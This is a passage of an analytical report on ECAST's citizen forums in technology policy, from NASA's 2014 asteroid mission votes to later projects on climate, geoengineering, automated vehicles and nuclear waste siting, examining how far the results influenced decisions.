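Tomblin and colleagues report that the nuclear option was the most popular overall, with an average of 62 per cent, though they warn against combining the scenarios. This warning is important because the average depends on how many frightening scenarios the organisers wrote. The nuclear option came third against a small asteroid. The figures for the gravity tractor are probably too low, because the ballot omitted it from the follow-up questions and participants had to write it in under "other".

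Many chose nuclear weapons reluctantly. Some worried about treaties, a failed launch or fallout, even after the experts had explained that an explosion in deep space would not contaminate the Earth. The researchers listed 28 difficulties from the reasons people wrote about the four-year threats. Of these, 18 were not in the briefing material, which is good evidence that participants were thinking for themselves. A film also influenced at least one table. David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, remembers that the planetarium played music from *Armageddon*, in which a nuclear bomb saves the world from an asteroid, and that his table wanted to do it "Armageddon-style".

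In both morning sessions, participants also voted on who should be in charge, and could again choose several answers. For finding asteroids, 61 per cent chose an international partnership led by the United States and 57 per cent an international consortium that included NASA. For stopping them, the consortium led with 62 to 76 per cent. Support for private industry fell from 35 per cent to 10 per cent for the four-year threat, but was still 30 per cent for the asteroid that might devastate the whole planet. Concern about nuclear weapons may explain part of the shift towards the consortium, since 26 of the 27 written reasons that mentioned governance in the four-year scenarios also mentioned nuclear weapons.

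People later remembered these votes as more favourable to NASA than they were. In the oral history, Sue Hakala, another Phoenix participant, recalls that every table wanted NASA, rather than a private company, to do the job. Farooque describes a shift towards a "NASA-led" consortium. On the ballot, the consortium merely included NASA, and the explanatory card described governments reporting to a United Nations network. Only 28 per cent wanted NASA to work alone on finding asteroids, and no more than 18 per cent on stopping them.

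### The vote on the mission

The session NASA was waiting for came after lunch. In Massachusetts, 78 of the 86 people who voted (90.7 per cent) chose Option B, as did 58 of 93 (62.4 per cent) in Arizona. The combined total was 136 of 179, or 76 per cent. The tables divided in much the same way, with 21 for B, four for A and two unable to agree.

A clear majority chose B overall, as did a majority at each site. Kaplan and colleagues call this preference "nearly unanimous", which fits Boston, where all 12 tables chose B, but not Phoenix, where more than a third of the voters chose A. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* (2015) likewise describes a consensus.

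The reasons people wrote were sensible and matched the real differences between the options. Thirty-one people mentioned going to Mars and 24 mentioned the gravity tractor, and all of them voted for B. Eighteen mentioned the asteroid sample, and most of them voted for A. One Phoenix table had read that Option A might bring back a loose pile of rubble, and asked the experts whether that would ruin the mission. The experts answered that astronauts could still visit and study it, and the table chose A. At another table in the same room, a participant dismissed A because rubble would be "useless", and nobody corrected the mistake, although the experts' answer had been on the screen.

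However, the design may have favoured Option B. Participants voted on which option was better "given NASA's Proving Ground strategy", a series of missions, mostly near the moon, to prepare for Mars. The briefing material had already described B as more useful for Mars and for planetary defence, and participants had just spent three hours on planetary defence. One person in Phoenix complained that the cards were biased and that "NASA wants us to select B". A participant at another table called the question leading.

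Tomblin and colleagues concluded that the wording had not unduly influenced the vote, but they acknowledged that the morning sessions may have made planetary defence seem more urgent. A European probe landed on a comet in the week between the forums, which may also have had an effect; one Boston table compared the landing to Option B. With only two forums and no comparison group, nobody can separate these influences from a real difference between the cities. The written reasons are therefore more useful than the 76 per cent figure, because a manager could check them against the engineering regardless of what prompted them.

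### More votes than people

In the last session, participants voted on three kinds of mission to Mars. Forty-eight per cent of the votes were for astronauts in orbit directing robots on the surface, 35 per cent for a permanent settlement and 17 per cent for a short landing. The researchers took this to mean that slightly more than half of the participants wanted people to land.

The Arizona total is 107 votes from 98 people because some participants ticked more than one box and the researchers counted every tick. Massachusetts has 89 votes from 88 people. The orbital mission received 94 of the 196 ticks, or 48 per cent. If each of those 94 ticks came from a different person, just over half of the 186 people who attended chose it. The apparent majority for landing may depend on people who also wanted to orbit first. The order of the three options is probably correct, but the figures do not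 establish which side of the argument over landing had more supporters.

Among participants, 68 per cent said they supported the Proving Ground strategy, 28 per cent were unsure and 4 per cent said they did not. NASA wanted to know whether the public would accept developing equipment step by step, as budgets allowed, without a fixed plan for Mars. Only half of the written comments clearly touched on any part of that idea, and ECAST recommended giving it its own session next time.

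Participants in this session did not keep to the question of "how." At one table, a participant remarked that nobody had mentioned a purpose for going to Mars, and the group began to argue about it. Similar arguments started at most of the other tables that had observers.

### What NASA did with the results

ECAST delivered an interim report on the mission vote on 1 December 2014 and a supplement on 10 December. That day NASA analysts briefed the mission's managers on the results, six days before a meeting meant to inform the choice. The managers then decided that they needed more time, and NASA announced in March 2015 that it had chosen Option B. (A footnote in ECAST's report gives the date as April 2014, seven months before the forums.)

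The results arrived in time, the decision-makers heard them, and their choice agreed with the vote. It is harder to say how much the vote contributed. Kessler, who had reason to claim success, says his team understood that the forum data "were not a part of the final decision criteria", although NASA's leaders asked for a summary as additional information. Kaplan and colleagues write that the decision rested on many technical factors and that the process included the citizens' feedback.

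Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defense officer, goes further. He recalls that the agency was struggling with the choice and that public support for B was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold", though he would not call it the deciding factor. His testimony is valuable because it comes from inside the agency, but it is a hedged recollection from eight years later. In the same interview, Johnson says that he and his colleagues already thought B was the most logical approach and expected the public to agree. A vote that confirms what officials already prefer may reassure them or give them a better argument, but nobody can tell from the outcome whether it changed anything, which a vote for Option A would have tested much better.

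Johnson's caution is sometimes lost when others repeat his account. In *Boundary-Pushing Citizen Engagement* (2023), a set of replies to the oral history in Issues in Science and Technology, two researchers write that public support "pushed it over the threshold", without his "maybe". The Brookings commentary, whose writer had recently published a paper with the project's leader, David Guston, is more careful. It allows that NASA could have chosen Option B on technical merits alone, and argues that the forums let the agency also call its decision "socially robust". *Taming Complexity* makes the opposite mistake and accuses NASA of ignoring the participants because, it says, Option B was no use for planetary defence. In fact, the gravity tractor test was one of the participants' main reasons for choosing that option.

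There is no good evidence for the larger claim that the forums helped to create NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The dates permit it, since NASA set up the office in January 2016, 14 months after the forums, but the idea was older. ECAST itself told participants on its cards that some people had already recommended such an office and that a NASA task force had estimated its budget. When participants voted on who should lead the search for asteroids, a new US office got 26 per cent, the lowest figure for any named choice. Johnson says the forums were the only time in 40 years of government service that he had talked directly with the public. He says he learned from them how important people thought it was for NASA to do this work, but he does not connect them with the office.

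The Asteroid Initiative was cancelled in 2017, before any spacecraft had collected a boulder. NASA has not held another forum of this kind. Kessler says that people at the agency still speak well of the experiment, but that it had depended on a budget, support from senior leaders, a mandate to work with unusual partners, and someone willing to take the risk. NASA's communications staff mostly send information out, and after the Grand Challenge nobody had the job of bringing in citizens' judgements.

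## The later forum method and how to judge a forum's influence

The NASA forums produced results in time for a decision, but NASA had largely settled the agenda. ECAST spent the next five years changing its method, mainly so that the public could help choose the questions. Kaplan and colleagues, who worked on the projects, describe three phases: problem framing, the forum, and results and integration. A project takes 18 months to three years, so ECAST no longer had the speed Sclove had promised.

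### Framing the problem

ECAST starts with focus groups of 15 to 20 people in two or three places, each lasting a full day or two half-days. At first the participants get almost no background. A group on driverless cars, for example, talks about transport in general, and what its members hope for and worry about. The organisers then introduce the technology and the concerns they have found in the academic literature. This shows which worries people bring with them and which they pick up from experts. ECAST can also compare the focus groups with the later forum, where everyone will have read a briefing.

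ECAST tried the idea in 2017 with 23 people in Baltimore and in Cumberland, a small city in rural Maryland. Without any help, the participants raised many of the issues in the literature, and they also added new ones. Their priorities differed from the experts' and between the two cities. The Kettering Foundation, which studies democratic practice, paid for the work. Farooque's curriculum vitae lists the grant as $20,000, which also covered a discussion guide for other groups. The grant was large for hearing from 23 people, but small compared with the cost of a whole forum on the wrong questions.

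ECAST next holds a workshop for experts and stakeholders, which is meant to correct the NASA project's reliance on its sponsor's own experts. ECAST tries to include advocates from every side. Attendees discuss which trade-offs matter, what forum participants need to know and what the focus groups said. A committee of experts then checks the materials, and ECAST tests them at a small trial forum. In a project for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), this kind of design work took up the first of three years.

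All this makes it harder for a sponsor to control the agenda, but ECAST still has to turn a few dozen people's worries and a workshop's advice into ballot questions.

### The forum and its results

The forum still follows the World Wide Views format, with 80 to 100 people. Most changes to it address complaints from 2012 and 2014. Cards set out the views of opposing stakeholders. Many projects give each city a session on a local question. In the projects on solar geoengineering and automated vehicles, participants could also choose not to go ahead at all, an option NASA's participants did not have.

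Stipends of $100 each can total up to $10,000 per forum, and every table needs a trained facilitator. ECAST kept other costs down in the NOAA project by training museum staff to reuse the same materials. Teams from the later host museums watched the first forum in Boston, and six museums repeated the event after two pilots.

Afterwards, researchers sort the written reasons and the observers' notes into themes, some from the framing phase and others from what people wrote. Collecting reasons corrects the main weakness of the 2012 votes, which came without them. Kaplan and colleagues do not mention a second person checking the sorting. The lack of such a check was a weakness of the NASA analysis.

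ECAST then shows preliminary results to experts and likely users at a second workshop and asks them what to examine further. It borrowed this step from the NASA project, where agency staff had helped with the analysis. The workshop also helps the team choose what to analyse, because a forum produces more material than the team has time for. The drawback is that likely users help decide which findings get attention, so unwelcome findings may be ignored.

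By 2021 ECAST had held 40 forums in 18 cities with about 2,100 participants. That total is a little generous because it includes 11 online sessions with 299 people and the 23 people in the Maryland focus groups. Kaplan and colleagues thought the online sessions were a poor substitute for meeting in person and required no less staffing.

### What became of the results

The table combines Kaplan and colleagues' account of four projects with the grants listed in Farooque's curriculum vitae. The grants do not include contributions from universities, museums and local hosts.

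| Project | Participants | Grants | Grant money per participant | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate resilience (NOAA), 2015–18 | 489 | $499,901 | $1,020 | Some local planners used the results, many did not |
| Solar geoengineering research, 2017–19 | 202 | $299,574 | $1,480 | No traceable effect |
| Automated vehicles, 2018–19 | 317 | $260,000 | $820 | Buffalo's transport planners used them |
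| Nuclear waste, 2016–17 | None | $1,080,170 | – | Five forums cancelled |

NOAA wanted museums and communities to get better at discussing hazards such as extreme weather, and left local planners to decide what to do with the results. Kaplan and colleagues think more planners would have trusted the results if they had been more involved throughout.

The geoengineering project began when Harvard scientists asked ECAST to hold a forum on their planned field experiment in reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. ECAST was wary of helping to make a contested experiment acceptable, so it proposed broader forums on whether and how anyone should do such research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for them. According to CSPO's *Operationalizing Public Participation in Federal Science & Tech Policy* (2023), the report of a workshop with federal staff, very few forum participants rejected the technology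 outright. Most wanted open research in small steps, first with computer models, then in the laboratory and finally outdoors. But no particular official or funder was waiting for this advice.

In Buffalo, the regional transportation council hosted its own forum with ECAST's materials and used the results in its strategic planning for automated vehicles. Kaplan and colleagues do not describe what the council would have planned without the forum.

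The nuclear waste forums were meant to help the Department of Energy (DOE) work out "consent-based siting", in which communities agree to take waste instead of having it forced on them. ECAST had designed and scheduled all five forums before they were cancelled. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the cancellation to the change of administration after the 2016 election, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames the Trump administration for ending the wider siting effort. CSPO's *A Science Policy Outsider’s Theory of Change*, an essay by one of the project's organisers, reports instead that Obama's DOE cancelled the effort in its last days because it expected a return to Yucca Mountain. The essay is more specific and comes from someone who was there, so it is probably right about the timing, but on either account the project ended because of the election.

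### A live decision and an inside champion

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that results are most useful when a forum has a direct link to a policy decision and a "process champion" inside the organisation making it. The cases fit this quite well. NASA and Buffalo had both, and the geoengineering project had neither. NOAA supported its forums, but the local planners meant to use the results had often not asked for them. The 2009 climate forums addressed a pending decision in Copenhagen but had no known champion in the US delegation.

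Christopher Torres reached a similar view from interviews with people involved in the NASA, DOE and NOAA projects. *Technology, Public Participation, and the American Bureaucracy* stresses the role of "policy entrepreneurs", officials who push for a new practice from inside an agency. *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, by Torres and Fowler, describes how these officials worked at NASA. They met colleagues singly or in small groups, presented the forums as an extension of existing policy, and positioned themselves to control the story and the pace.

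Staff at the 2021 workshop described obstacles that such people face. They were unsure how the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts how agencies collect information from the public, applied to forums. They also doubted that senior managers would sit through a demonstration lasting several hours, and asked for one-page summaries instead.

The rule is still weaker than it looks, because ECAST drew it from the same few cases that support it. An official who fights for a forum probably already wants to use the results, and Buffalo's council was willing to spend its own money on the exercise before anyone had voted. A champion may therefore be a sign that an organisation is willing to listen, rather than the cause of that willingness. Either way, the practical advice is to avoid running a forum for people who have not asked for one. The DOE case shows that being asked is not enough, since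 the department had a live question and had committed over a million dollars.

A forum's influence would be easier to judge if officials wrote down beforehand what they expected to choose and why, then explained afterwards what had changed. Agency staff at the workshop suggested something similar, a "record of engagement" listing each project's methods and results. Kaplan and colleagues admit that ECAST does not formally measure its outcomes. They suggest that the breadth of its portfolio and its new partnerships fit accepted measures of success, but these are evidence of the network's growth rather than its effect on decisions.

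Without such a record, claims can start to sound more certain as people repeat them. Kaplan and colleagues report that a NASA official said at a public event in 2018 that the participants' concern about asteroids had influenced the creation of the agency's planetary defence office. Weller, Govani and Farooque (2025) wrote in *Supporting Federal Decision Making through Participatory Technology Assessment* that the results "informed the development" of the office. The official's remark is some evidence of influence, but the idea for the office was older than the forums.

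### Independence or use

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off that better organisation will not remove. Working closely with NASA got the results to the people making the decision, but the questions followed NASA's priorities. ECAST was independent of the Harvard experiment, so it could ask whether the research should happen at all, and the process was more credible to opponents. However, the results had no obvious user. Kaplan and colleagues leave the trade-off unresolved and ask other practitioners to debate it.

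The automated vehicle project is the best compromise so far. A coalition that included the carmaker Audi, the Federal Highway Administration and a public transport association advised on the common sessions, so no single member could easily set the agenda. Local partners helped design a separate session on their own problems, and this was the part Buffalo used. But it took almost a year to find and train four host cities. The organisers had also expected transport planners to be the main audience, but found that industry was more interested.

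### Did participants change their minds?

A forum may also influence the people who attend it. On 6 June 2015, about 10,000 people took part in World Wide Views on Climate and Energy at 97 forums around the world. ECAST ran the four American forums, in Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota, with 275 participants.

In *The Impact of Public Deliberation on Climate Change Opinions Among U.S. Citizens*, Ghimire and colleagues (2021) surveyed participants about a month before the event and again straight afterwards. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement), which gave 195 usable pairs of responses. Agreement rose significantly on five of the statements. Participants became more likely to think, for example, that climate change already affected their lives, that it would harm their children's lives, and that international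 agreements and new technology would help.

Participants became more worried and more hopeful, but their views did not change significantly on whether people must accept much lower incomes and less comfort to avoid serious climate problems, or on whether environmentalists had exaggerated the danger.

The study's most striking claim is that people on the right or in the centre changed their views more than people on the left. Their answers changed significantly on four statements, compared with two for the left. But only 15 per cent of participants, fewer than 30 people, placed themselves on the right, and the researchers combined them with the 35 per cent who were neutral. The result may therefore mostly reflect changes among people in the centre. People on the left may also have started with higher scores and had less room to change.

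The study had no control group, and one of the researchers had helped organise the forums. Ghimire and colleagues argue, reasonably, that no major political or climate event in the weeks between the surveys could explain the change. Their view that the table discussions caused it is harder to accept, because participants had also read a booklet and watched videos. They treat movement towards the international consensus as a sign that deliberation worked, but a good lecture might have had the same effect.

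### Framing, representation and acceptance

Scholars outside the network have long worried that participation only confirms what its organisers already think. Andrew Stirling, whom Kaplan and colleagues cite, argued in 2008 that questions designed by experts can reinforce the experts' existing commitments. The problem is still current, and Bauer's *Call for papers* announced that a technology assessment journal was planning a special issue on it. ECAST responds with the framing phase and the option to say no. This is a good answer where ECAST controls the design, but a weaker one where a sponsor has already fixed the subject.

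Federal staff at the workshop asked whether agencies would accept the results as valid evidence. ECAST answers that it seeks a diverse group rather than a statistical sample and does not estimate what the whole population thinks. It also points to NASA, whose staff came to trust the analysis by taking part in it. Kaplan and colleagues concede that holding most forums in big cities left out rural people.

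ECAST's members sometimes make claims about the wider public. Based on 186 people in two cities, Weller and colleagues write that "public audiences" gave priority to an American role in planetary defence. They also object that people who comment on federal rules online are self-selected, though forum applicants are too.

The most serious worry, which ECAST shares, is that agencies will use forums to win acceptance for plans they have already made. Practitioners at the workshop warned that engagement aimed only at building trust becomes a "checkbox" exercise, and the CSPO essay raises the question of whether the DOE wanted the public to shape its choice or merely accept it. ECAST acted on this concern when it refused to run a forum solely on the Harvard experiment.

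Its arguments to officials support the opposite view. Some workshop participants feared that a forum might halt useful research, and the practitioners reassured them that no such case had been documented. A critic could cite this as evidence that forums never stop anything. Weller and colleagues also warn against checkbox exercises, yet they list "social acceptability" among the benefits for agencies.

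Much of the evidence on these points comes from people with a stake in the findings. Organisers wrote or co-wrote five of the seven main studies of the American forums: ECAST's 2012 report, the 2013 paper by Delborne and colleagues, the NASA report, Kaplan and colleagues' article and the 2015 opinion study. The other two are Torres's dissertation and his article with Fowler. ECAST's David Tomblin sat on the dissertation committee, and its chair, Jen Schneider, had co-written the 2013 paper. Organisers know things outsiders cannot, and these organisers often report their own failures. But nobody independent has checked how planners used the results in Buffalo or in the NOAA cities.

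### The network since 2021

In 2021 ECAST had another 35 forums planned and expected them to double the number of participants and add at least 24 places. Three on human genome editing went ahead with 125 people, plus an online one with 25. The other 32 are harder to trace. In June 2023 the workshop report still listed 28 for NOAA as planned, but Farooque's curriculum vitae includes a 2022 article on that project, which suggests that at least some of the work took place. CSPO's *Reinventing Participatory Technology Assessment* (2024) gives a running total of over 3,000 people in more than 30 cities, compared with the roughly 4,200 people and 42 cities implied by the plan.

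Newer work has concentrated on energy and climate. CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment* lists projects on carbon removal in the United States and Canada, fusion energy, and a plant in Vinton, Louisiana, that would remove carbon dioxide from the air. In Vinton, CSPO asked residents how they wanted the developer and the DOE to deal with them, a narrower question than whether they wanted the plant.

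The largest project revived the cancelled nuclear waste forums. The Biden administration restarted consent-based siting, beginning with temporary storage, and chose Arizona State University to lead one of 12 consortia with a grant of $1,978,234. The university's team collected science fiction stories and held community dialogues before designing the forums. Its *Consortium for Community Engagement Innovation and Learning on Consent Based Siting* (2024) gives January and February 2025 as the planned dates for the forums, but several took place that summer.

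This time the work continued after a change of administration. CRESP (2025), a nuclear risk research consortium, notes that in early 2025 the DOE replaced the term "consent-based siting" with "collaboration-based siting." The new term is a weaker commitment, since a community can collaborate without giving its consent.

The project, known as 3CAZ, held forums in Parker, Flagstaff, Phoenix, Yuma and Sahuarita. 3CAZ's *Forums* records 62 people in Yuma, 31 in Sahuarita and 49 at two youth forums in Tempe, and 3CAZ's *Phoenix Forum* (2025) records 56 in Phoenix. Attendance was well below ECAST's usual target of 80 to 100, but the forums reached the smaller places that earlier projects had missed. Participants set priorities for how communities and the DOE should work together on a temporary storage site. 3CAZ's *About* states that the project is not volunteering Arizona to take the waste. Nevertheless,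 the question is how to build such a site, much as NASA's was how to capture an asteroid.

The team presented its results at a public event in January 2026, according to 3CAZ's *Insights and Imagination*. That month the DOE asked states whether they were interested in hosting "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine reactors, fuel reprocessing, waste disposal and data centres. This gave the Arizona results a possible use. The CSPO essay describes both developments but does not report that the DOE has used the results.

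ECAST now works mainly through CSPO, with the Boston museum and SciStarter, Darlene Cavalier's citizen science organisation. Weller and colleagues put its funding at more than $6 million over ten years, but acknowledge that outside bodies such as ECAST have had "limited or diffuse ties" to federal decisions. They want the government to set up its own unit in the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that serves the White House. The unit would cost $3.5 million to $5 million a year and start with two or three projects annually. The three had published a memo with the same title in December 2020, before the previous change of administration.
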